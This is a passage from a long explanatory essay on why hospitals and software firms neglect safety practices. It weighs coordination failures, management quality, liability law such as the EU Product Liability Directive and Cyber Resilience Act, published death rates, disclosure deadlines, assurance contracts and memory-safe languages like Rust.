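A dominant hospital may refuse even under that rule. If it lost 4 by sending records, because its patients could leave more easily, it would be worse off by 1 overall even if every other hospital took part. Assurance can bring in the hospitals that would gain from mutual sharing, but the dominant hospital would need a payment or a penalty to take part.

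Testing hospital tools is a different kind of problem, because a hospital that publishes its results also helps others that use the same tool. Any hospital can run a sepsis alarm silently for a few months and see how often it is right. Suppose this test costs $150,000 and saves $20,000 for each hospital that learns the result. If 300 hospitals use the alarm, the test is worth $6 million to them in total, but none would pay for it alone. Each would prefer that the others pay, so they probably wouldn't keep a nonbinding promise to share the cost. In practice, hospitals have less reason to wait for someone else's test, because an alarm that works on one hospital's patients may fail on another's.

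### Trade-offs and weak evidence

If early release is a sensible trade-off, customers who understand the bugs and bear all the harm should still choose it. Aaronson gives one reason they might. Yudkowsky had advised a start-up's founders not to show users their prototype until they had a definite hypothesis to test. Aaronson sided with the founders, because users may react to something the designers never thought to ask about. For example, users may never see the clever features because they can't work out how to create an account.

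Early release looks less sensible if a firm's own experts refuse to rely on its product, or if informed customers pay more to wait. One could also compare how firms treat the software they sell with how they treat the software they use themselves. A firm that tests its own payroll system for a year but sells a similar one after a month is probably passing some of the cost of bugs on to its customers.

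If weak evidence explains why hospitals neglect a practice, a convincing trial should soon change what they do. That explanation fits soybean oil fairly well, since doctors still lack good evidence for replacing it in every baby's feed. It doesn't fit chlorhexidine, which most of the Michigan hospitals still left out of their central-line kits twelve years after a randomised trial supported it.

### How much depends on the managers?

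Some hospitals may simply be badly run. VoxEU's *Why good practices really matter in healthcare* describes a way to measure management quality that the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed with several colleagues. Trained analysts interviewed the managers of heart and orthopaedic units in almost 1,200 hospitals in seven countries and scored each hospital from 1 to 5 on 20 practices, such as how it tracked its goals and what happened when it missed them. The managers didn't know the scoring criteria, and the interviewers didn't know how well each hospital performed.

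More than 80% of the variation in scores was between hospitals in the same country. Those hospitals mostly face the same laws and payment rules, so a national equilibrium can't easily explain why some are so much better managed than others. It might still explain why even the best hospitals in a country neglect something.

In Britain, hospitals that scored one point higher had a 6% lower death rate from heart attacks, a modest difference for a quarter of the whole scale. The survey team estimated that substantial increases in competition, hospital size and the share of managers with clinical training could together raise scores by almost half a point, which would mean about 3% fewer heart-attack deaths. These are correlations, and a hospital with more money might have both better managers and better equipment.

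*The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015), whose abstract appears in World Management Survey's *Healthcare*, gives stronger evidence that competition improves hospital management. English governments avoid closing hospitals where they expect a tight election, so some areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to their patients' health. Bloom, Van Reenen and two colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of competition. One more rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations, and survival after emergency heart attacks by 9.7%. The main worry is that politicians might also favour these areas in other ways, but the researchers checked for this and reached the same conclusion.

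The best evidence that managers themselves matter comes from Chile, where a 2003 law replaced an opaque way of choosing public hospital chief executives with open competition and higher pay. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero (2025) compared hospitals that had adopted the new system with those that hadn't yet. The in-hospital death rate had been 2.6%, and it fell by about 8% over the three years after adoption, or about two fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. Muñoz and Otero found no sign that hospitals were turning away sicker patients or that more people were dying at home.

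The Chilean reform also helps separate poor management from a principal–agent problem. If the old executives had been capable but badly rewarded, the same people should have done better on higher pay. Some won their jobs back under the new system, and their hospitals didn't improve. A later pay rise for doctors who ran hospitals had no visible effect on performance either. Muñoz and Otero concluded that the reform worked mainly by choosing different people, many with management training. But the performance bonuses were too badly designed to matter much, so better ones might still have changed how the old executives behaved.

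The English evidence is less encouraging. *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) tracks about 2,000 senior managers as they moved between public hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Managers who did well at one hospital didn't tend to do well at the next, although higher-paid managers tended to stay higher paid. They stayed less than four years on average, which may be too short to change an organisation with 4,500 employees. England had also given its existing managers more freedom and stricter targets, whereas Chile changed who got the job.

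Good practices may depend more on the hospital than on who runs it. Salehnejad, Ali and Proudlove (2022), in *The impact of management practices on relative patient mortality*, found that English hospital trusts with high or low death rates tended to keep them over five years, and that the differences were associated with management practices. They measured those practices with a staff survey, so employees may have rated their managers highly because the hospital was already doing well. Still, such lasting differences are consistent with coordination failures inside a hospital. For example, a nurse may say nothing about a skipped step because other nurses say nothing, even if each of them would speak up if the others did.

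Results elsewhere are mixed. The Chinese survey in *How Does Management Matter for Hospital Performance?* found that better management was significantly linked to four of 13 outcomes, including deaths from heart attacks but not the three other death rates. Chance alone would usually produce fewer than four significant links, but two of the four only just reached significance. *Are hospital management practices associated with enhanced quality of care* cites studies from eight countries that linked better management with better clinical outcomes, and one American study that found no link between management and deaths within 30 days.

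### Rules that keep new hospitals out

Inefficient hospitals can survive if patients can't recognise a better one or if the law prevents anyone from building one. Either condition defeats an argument described in Slate Star Codex, that existing hospitals must be about as good as possible because otherwise an entrepreneur would have opened a cheaper and better one, attracted all the patients and got rich.

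Many American states require a "certificate of need" before anyone can open or expand a hospital, and existing hospitals can object to an application. The 2010 health care law also largely stopped doctors from opening their own hospitals to treat Medicare patients. The English findings on competition suggest that such barriers could lead to more deaths. If these barriers were the main reason hospitals neglect safety practices, hospitals in states without certificate-of-need rules should have adopted the infection checklist much earlier.

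Michigan fits this explanation poorly, because its hospitals reduced infections during the Keystone project even though the state required certificates of need throughout. Software fits poorly too, since almost anyone can start a software firm, yet faulty programs are common. Easy entry may even lead firms to release earlier, because each has more rivals to beat. Competition seems most likely to raise quality when buyers can judge quality, or when prices are fixed and firms have few other ways to compete.

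### An experiment to separate the explanations

Suppose a government has 400 hospitals that all neglect the same safety practice. It could send 100 of them clear evidence, pay another 100 for good results, and offer a third 100 an assurance contract, a pledge that binds each hospital only if, say, 80 sign. It would leave the rest alone.

If a lack of information is the cause, the letters should work almost as well as the payments. If the cause is a principal–agent problem, in which executives know about the practice but don't benefit from it, only the payments should work, and hospitals would return to their old habits when the payments stopped. In a strict coordination failure, letters and small payments would do little, but the pledge would get nearly all the hospitals to switch at once. A temporary payment large enough to get most hospitals to switch would have a lasting effect, because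 none would want to go back alone.

If poor management is the cause, hospitals within each group would differ widely. Well-run hospitals would act on the letter, and badly run ones would struggle even with the money. If hospitals are right to neglect the practice, they would adopt it only while somebody paid them to, and their patients would be no better off.

Hanson's theory of hidden motives is harder to test, because families who want to show devotion might also want good results. His theory suggests that publishing infection rates would hardly affect where families take their relatives, whereas a famous surgeon would attract them. To test this, researchers would have to make the rates easy to find and understand. Otherwise, the rates might have little effect because families hadn't seen or understood them.

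### Can anyone find inadequacy anywhere?

In every large institution, someone makes decisions without bearing all the consequences, so a determined critic can always find a reason to call the institution inadequate. Yudkowsky warned that people who see inadequacy everywhere are, in effect, unable to tell which institutions are inadequate.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of medical practices are badly wrong, and a critic condemns 90% of those but also 60% of the sound ones. Only about 14% of the practices the critic condemns will be badly wrong. If a more careful critic also condemns 90% of the bad practices but only 10% of the sound ones, half of the practices that critic condemns will be badly wrong.

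Yudkowsky was particularly worried about false cynicism, such as explaining the deaths of babies on soybean-oil feeds by supposing that their parents don't really care about them. That explanation is simpler than one involving regulators, researchers and incentives, but it implies that few parents would go to extraordinary lengths. He pointed out that some drove for hours every month to collect fish oil from Boston. He also argued that once one cause accounts for most of the failure, a critic has less reason to add others.

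His evidence about the parents is thin, since he didn't say how many made the journey and how many didn't. Long drives are also a very visible kind of devotion, so they are evidence against parents' indifference but not against Hanson's theory. The method is still sound, because a charge of inadequacy should imply something the critic could look for and fail to find. The four questions can also show that an institution is not inadequate, as with the maker of a note-taking app that ships with minor bugs, or a hospital that keeps its old records system because replacing it would cost more than it gained.

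### Retraining is not coordination

Some critics accept the idea of an inadequate equilibrium but think people misapply it to ordinary costs and disagreements. One of them, who had taught introductory statistics, objected to a proposed example about statistical methods. Bayesian methods start with a probability for a hypothesis and revise it as data come in, while most textbooks teach frequentist methods, which don't. A supporter of Bayesian methods might say that people are stuck with frequentist ones because everyone else uses them.

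The critic, a Bayesian too, saw several other obstacles. Students would still need frequentist statistics to read older papers. Many scientists would need retraining, and some aren't convinced that Bayesian methods are better. For some problems the Bayesian calculation is much harder, and a simple frequentist one is usually good enough. An agreement to switch on the same day would remove none of these difficulties. But the critic thought moving from commercial journals to open ones was a real coordination problem.

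The best reply is to subtract the cost of changing from the gain before calling anything a failure. Suppose each researcher would gain 5 once everybody had switched methods. If retraining costs 8, they are right not to switch, and coordination wouldn't help. If it costs 3, each would be 2 better off after a joint switch but might still lose by switching alone. The cost and the coordination failure can exist together, as they did when retraining made the two hospitals' record format harder to leave. Disagreement is different, because people who doubt an improvement won't promise to adopt it, and they may be right.

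### When should an outsider overrule the experts?

Yudkowsky spends much of his book arguing that people defer to experts too readily. Scott Alexander, reviewing it on Slate Star Codex, found this the most disappointing part and called it "basically a hit job" on the outside view, the practice of judging a belief by how often people in a similar position turn out to be right. He gave the example of his father, who kept returning from sales presentations convinced that a time-share holiday home was a wonderful purchase, but never bought one because his family reminded him that buyers always regretted it. Yudkowsky asked what great things modest people had achieved by being modest, and Alexander answered that modesty is meant to avoid disasters like the time-share.

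The review on the blog Bayesian Investor adds that people who claim to detect inadequacy should have decent evidence that they are better at it than most. It notes that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, advises balancing the outside view with a theory about the particular case. Yudkowsky tends to treat the two as competing approaches.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that picking the right expert takes far less skill than being one. Someone who could never run 50 kilometres may still be able to guess which of four runners will win. He followed a group of economists who disagreed with the Bank of Japan's monetary policy rather than working out the right policy himself.

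His medical examples fit this defence quite well. He did well when he repeated the CDC's advice on central lines and sided with the doctors treating babies with failing livers. He did less well when he extended the case for fish oil to other babies. The outside view would have helped there, because many biologically plausible treatments fail in trials.

### Two thirds of the time, one person

Aaronson doubted that game theory is needed to explain most bad outcomes, because in most of his own struggles with bureaucracies the obstacle had been one unhelpful official. A commenter on his review replied that Yudkowsky was mainly writing about how institutions learn things, not about unhelpful officials. In the case of fish oil, the commenter thought the biggest problem was probably the manufacturer's decision not to seek American approval. Even with approval, someone would have had to publicize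 the treatment, and the commenter thought most problems of this kind were about information.

Aaronson's estimate comes from his own memories, and people remember an infuriating official better than a tedious procedure. One unhelpful person also can't explain why many institutions make the same mistake. It's unlikely that each of the 54 Michigan hospitals without chlorhexidine in their kits employed someone who refused to buy it. Since a letter was enough to change so many of them, many of the people in charge had probably never considered the question.

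## What has moved hospitals and software firms to do better?

A letter like the one in Michigan wouldn't persuade a software firm to give up sales to a rival, or an executive to give up revenue. When money is the obstacle, somebody has to change who pays, as Medicare tried to do for hospital infections in 2008.

### A penalty of about $300 per hospital

In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra for treating certain infections and injuries that patients get in hospital, including central-line infections. The aim was to make hospitals bear the cost of harm they could have prevented.

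Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, measured the policy's effect using infection counts from 398 hospitals. They looked at central-line and urinary-catheter infections, which the policy covered, and ventilator-associated pneumonia, which it didn't. All three had been falling before 2008, and the policy made no measurable difference to any of them. The counts came from the hospitals' infection reports to CDC rather than their bills, which matters because a hospital that loses money on a billing code can stop using the code without preventing any infections.

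The penalty was tiny because Medicare already paid a fixed sum for most stays. An infection brought in more money only if it moved the patient into a better-paid category, and many patients with central lines were ill enough to be in one anyway. The blog post *Does pay for performance in HAI pay off?* (2012) cites Peter McNair's estimate that the policy, which covered six conditions, cost American hospitals about $1.1 million a year in total, or about $300 for each of roughly 3,500 hospitals. We can therefore learn little from the policy's failure about what a serious penalty would do.

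Medicare's next penalty was much larger. Since October 2014, the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for infections and injuries have lost 1% of their Medicare payments for the year. Roshun Sankaran and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2019) compared hospitals whose scores fell just on either side of the penalty cutoff. These hospitals should have been almost identical apart from the penalty, yet the penalised ones didn't improve significantly more. The comparison can't show whether the threat of a penalty had already made every hospital more careful.

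Luck also weakens a penalty based on rank. Suppose a hospital's patients spend 5,000 days a year with central lines, and its true rate is one infection per 1,000 days. It will average five infections a year, but chance alone can easily produce two in one year and eight in the next. An executive who sees the hospital's rank swing with these counts may reasonably doubt that another training session would change it.

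Penalties for readmissions, which began in October 2012 and can reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments, seemed to work better. Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) found that readmissions for the conditions the penalties covered fell from 21.5% to 17.8% between 2007 and 2015, while those for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. But Medicare had also started accepting more diagnoses on each bill, so patients looked sicker on paper and the risk-adjusted rates fell without any change in care. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) estimated that allowing for this roughly halved the effect credited to the penalties.

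Critics also object that penalties take money from hospitals whose patients are poor and often return for reasons the hospital can't control. Medicare responded by comparing each hospital's readmissions with those of hospitals that treat a similar share of poor patients. That is fairer to the hospitals, but it means accepting worse results for poor patients.

### Europe makes software firms liable

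The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software like any other product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

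The new rules cover products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left out products released on that day. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a late correction changed this to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the old law.

Each member state also has to pass its own law by 9 December, and many were running late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve states had not published a draft. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported five days before the deadline that the Austrian government had not sent parliament a bill. People in a country without a new law generally can't use the directive directly against a private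 firm. They have to rely on the old national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive removes two protections that software firms have had. A firm can no longer use its licence to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. And once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test records. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Disclosure helps with asymmetric information, but only after somebody has been hurt.

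The rules also cover software updates. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. A software firm can't use this defence for a program it still controls if the damage came from a bad update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. But releasing a patch doesn't by itself prove that the previous version was defective, so this rule doesn't discourage firms from fixing faults.

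The directive leaves out most of the harm that bad software does. It covers deaths, injuries, damage to property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for work, but not stolen data, businesses' own losses or pure financial loss, so Delta could not have used it to recover its $500 million. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents, whose sellers will be liable for harm to people even when they are not at fault, but not for money that an agent loses.

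The invented firm from earlier bore $10,000 of the cost of each bug, its users bore $40,000, and it shipped with 50 bugs after 3.5 months of testing. If the directive covered a quarter of the users' losses, and users recovered all of that quarter, each bug would cost the firm $20,000. It would then test for about 6.9 months and ship with 25 bugs. If it had to pay all of its users' losses, it would ship with 10.

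In *Product liability extended*, the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) object that liability has no ceiling and that people will probably sue more often. A large firm can spread that risk over millions of sales, but a single claim could ruin a small one. The directive offers small firms only limited help. A small firm that supplies software for a larger manufacturer's product can get the manufacturer to agree not to recover compensation from it, but the injured person can still sue the small firm.

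Volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, are exempt from liability for defects if they don't supply it commercially. A company that builds their code into its own product is liable for defects in that code. This puts the cost on the company that earns money from the code, though it may then press the volunteers to fix the defects for free.

Another objection is that liability will slow innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament as saying, on the related question of AI, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". This reply works for products that injure people, but it is weaker when fear of lawsuits delays a useful program by a year. However, the directive creates no liability for a program that is merely slow or annoying.

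### Duties before anyone is hurt

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, even if no victim sues. It applies to nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of such an attack and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

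The remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027, as Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) confirmed in September. From then on, firms may not release products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A firm can still ship a program with bugs it hasn't found, but the law also requires regular security testing to stop firms from remaining ignorant on purpose.

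The two European laws reinforce each other. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A firm that knowingly ships a product with an exploitable security hole in 2028 could therefore face a fine and have a much harder time defending itself against anyone injured as a result.

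Products already on sale in December 2027 are mostly exempt from the new design rules unless their makers substantially modify them. Manufacturers must still report exploited flaws in these products. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that this duty covers even products they no longer support, although they don't have to search their old products for flaws.

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Regulation 2024/2847 amending the Cyber Resilience Act*. Small firms don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law. Greenbone sells security products, so it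 has an incentive to alarm software producers.

The United States has no comparable law. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software firms liable if they neglected reasonable precautions, but Congress didn't pass such a law. Americans harmed by faulty software mostly depend on contracts, which usually protect the seller, and courts disagree about whether software is a product at all. The government used to require its software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that general requirement as too burdensome and left the decision to each agency.

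Medical devices are an exception. Since 2023, companies seeking approval for a new device that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and patching security flaws. An American hospital may therefore have a stronger guarantee about the software in a new infusion pump than about the system that stores its patients' records.

### What happened when New York published death rates

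Publishing results directly addresses the lemons problem. In 1990 New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that the adjusted rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

Death rates after bypass surgery were falling outside New York too. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that the rate among Medicare patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. Publishing death rates may explain the difference, but Massachusetts later had a large fall without publishing any.

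The figures clearly helped one hospital in Albany. Its overall death rate was high, and the staff traced the problem to emergency operations, where 11 of 42 patients had died in 1992. Surgeons had been operating before these patients were stable. The hospital began stabilising them first, and in 1993 none of its 54 emergency patients died.

The main objection to publishing death rates is that surgeons can also improve theirs by refusing patients who are likely to die. In a survey in Pennsylvania, which published similar figures, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states and concluded that the reports had shifted surgery towards healthier patients and made outcomes worse for sicker ones. New York later left patients in shock out of its published figures,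 so surgeons could treat them without harming their records. That fixes the worst case, but surgeons will always know things about a patient that the risk adjustment misses.

Patients seem to make little use of the figures. In 2004 Bill Clinton had bypass surgery at the Manhattan hospital with the highest death rate for the operation in the state's latest report. He may have had good reasons, since a former president can choose his surgeon. In Wisconsin, Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared hospitals whose safety scores were published with others that received their scores privately or not at all. The hospitals with published scores did more to improve, especially if their scores were bad, but those with bad scores didn't lose patients.

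Hanson's theory correctly predicts that published rates hardly affect where patients go. But hospitals still improved, apparently because their managers cared about their reputations. Publication can therefore lead hospitals to improve even if families never read the report.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Software firms also fear publicity. A researcher who finds a security hole can tell the firm privately and wait, or tell everyone. A firm that is told privately may put off the repair for months, since its customers don't know they are in danger. Immediate publication alerts customers but also criminals. Researchers usually compromise by setting a deadline, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the firm has fixed it.

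The best-known evidence that this hurries firms comes from Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang (2010), who found that disclosure made a firm nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a firm has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, the patch will take 100 days on average. If disclosure raises the chance to 2.5%, the average falls to 40 days. The study was observational, so flaws that became public may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

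Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products and gives firms 90 days to fix them. Firms fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. They took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Most of these firms were large companies such as Microsoft and Apple, so their speed is weak evidence of what a small firm could manage.

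The objection to deadlines is that users suffer if the firm misses one. Project Zero allows up to 14 extra days when a patch is nearly ready. Since 2021 it has also normally waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. But attackers can study the patch, and a volunteer who maintains an open-source program in the evenings may be unable to meet any deadline. Twice as many flaws are on record as a year earlier, so more maintainers will be unable to meet deadlines.

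### Promises that bind only if others sign

Payments and publicity do little for the two hospitals stuck on an old record format, since each already wants to switch if the other does. An assurance contract solves their problem. Under this contract, each hospital can sign a promise to adopt the new format, and the promise takes effect only if both sign. Hospital A's payoffs are as follows.

| | B signs | B doesn't sign |
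|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 5 | 3 |
| **A doesn't sign** | 3 | 3 |

Switching alone would have left A with 1, but A can't lose by signing, however unlikely B is to join. If both sign, they don't need a court to enforce the promise, since neither would gain by breaking it.

The contract alone doesn't help the two software firms, because each would still gain by breaking its promise to release carefully. The contract would need a fine for releasing too early, and somebody would have to check how well each firm had tested. With the fine in place, signing is safe for the same reason it was safe for the hospitals. But rivals who agree to hold back their products risk trouble with competition law, since the same agreement could protect them from having to improve.

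In larger groups, a plan can also fail because some members don't contribute. Suppose 100,000 users would each save $16 if a firm delayed its program to remove more bugs, and each could pledge $10, payable only if the pledges reached $1 million. No user would risk wasting money on a failed campaign. But the $1 million target requires every user to pledge, so a single user who forgets can ruin the plan. If the target is lower, a user who thinks the others will reach it can save $10 by not pledging.

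The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed that the organiser promise that, if the contract fails, everyone who signed will get a small bonus. If the bonus is worth 0.5 to a hospital, A gets 3.5 by signing when B refuses, and 5 when B signs too. It gets 3 if it doesn't sign, so signing is now better in both cases. Both hospitals should therefore sign, and the organiser should never have to pay. An organiser who misjudges the hospitals could lose a lot of money, which may be one reason such contracts are rare.

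Internet companies have made a similar joint move without a formal contract. The internet was running out of addresses and needed a new format, IPv6. Roughly one user in 2,000 had a faulty set-up that would make a website slow or unreachable if it offered both formats. A site that moved first would have looked broken to those users while its rivals seemed fine. Google, Facebook, Yahoo and others therefore tried the new format on the same day in June 2011, and many sites turned it on permanently in June 2012. Fewer than 1% of Google's users reached it over IPv6 in 2012, and more than 40% did by 2024. Adoption was still slow because the shared date did not reduce the cost of replacing old equipment.

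Governments can also order everyone to switch. Since the end of 2022, American vendors of certified EHRs have had to let other programs read records in a common format called FHIR. This requirement supports the rules against information blocking. A mandate can bind a dominant hospital or vendor that would never sign a voluntary contract.

The government can choose badly for everyone at once. England's National Programme for IT picked records systems for whole regions, often against the hospitals' wishes. The government began to dismantle it in 2011, and a parliamentary committee later put the programme's cost at £9.8 billion. A rule about the format for exchanging records is less risky, because hospitals can still choose their own software and replace it if it is bad.

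### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In January 2002, after a year of damaging worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The company then stopped developing Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched their code for flaws. It later required security reviews for its main products.

Steve Lipner and Michael Howard of Microsoft (2005) compared two server versions of Windows. Microsoft issued 62 serious security bulletins in the first year after it released Windows 2000, and 24 in the first year after it released Windows Server 2003. These are Microsoft's own counts. Some of the drop came from shipping the new version with risky features turned off, but that is a good way to make customers safer when most of them don't use those features.

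Gates didn't need an agreement with rivals, because Microsoft already dominated the market and its customers had begun to complain. One prominent adviser had told companies hit by the worms to consider replacing Microsoft's web server. This fits Anderson and Moore's account of the industry quite well, since they expected a firm to add more security after winning its market. A start-up that stopped all development for two months might not survive long enough to benefit.

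Microsoft's reform didn't last without attention either. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. A government review board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft again told its staff to put security first, and this time it tied part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. Improvements can lapse in the same way at a hospital whose infection rate depends on one determined doctor.

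### A language that rules out the mistake

A more durable reform makes the mistake hard to commit. In the older languages C and C++, a program can read or write past the end of a list, as CrowdStrike's Falcon did. Attackers can often use such errors to take over a machine. Microsoft has traced about 70% of its serious flaws to mistakes in handling memory, and Google has found about the same share in its Chrome browser. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, because the program either fails to build or stops before it touches the wrong memory.

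Google began writing much of the new code for its Android phones in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share didn't drop just because people found more flaws of other kinds.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code, because programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 memory flaws, its programmers remove them at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and new C++ code adds 20 a year, so the total stays at 100. If they write all new code in Rust instead, and that code adds no memory flaws, about 37 will be left after five years.

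In November 2025 Jeff Vander Stoep of Google reported that Android's roughly five million lines of Rust code had contained one potential memory vulnerability, which the team fixed before release. The company's C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines. Even with five more undiscovered flaws, the Rust code's rate would be more than 800 times lower. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because the code is newer and people have had less time to search it. Rust also doesn't fix a badly designed login page, and even if Falcon had been written in Rust, it could still have crashed Windows by stopping safely at the wrong moment.

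Firms worry that a stricter language will slow them down. Google found that its programmers had to withdraw changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and spent 25% less time reviewing them. The programmers may have chosen easier tasks for Rust, although Google tried to compare changes of similar size. Small firms still have to pay for retraining, and a company with old C code on millions of cheap devices may have a chip supplier that supports only C.

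If Google's experience holds elsewhere, some of the conflict between speed and care disappears. Suppose a tool cut the cost of careful release by 2 in the hasty-release game. A careful firm would then earn 5 against a careful rival and 3 against a hasty one, while a hasty firm would earn 4 and 2. Both firms would release carefully without a contract or a fine.
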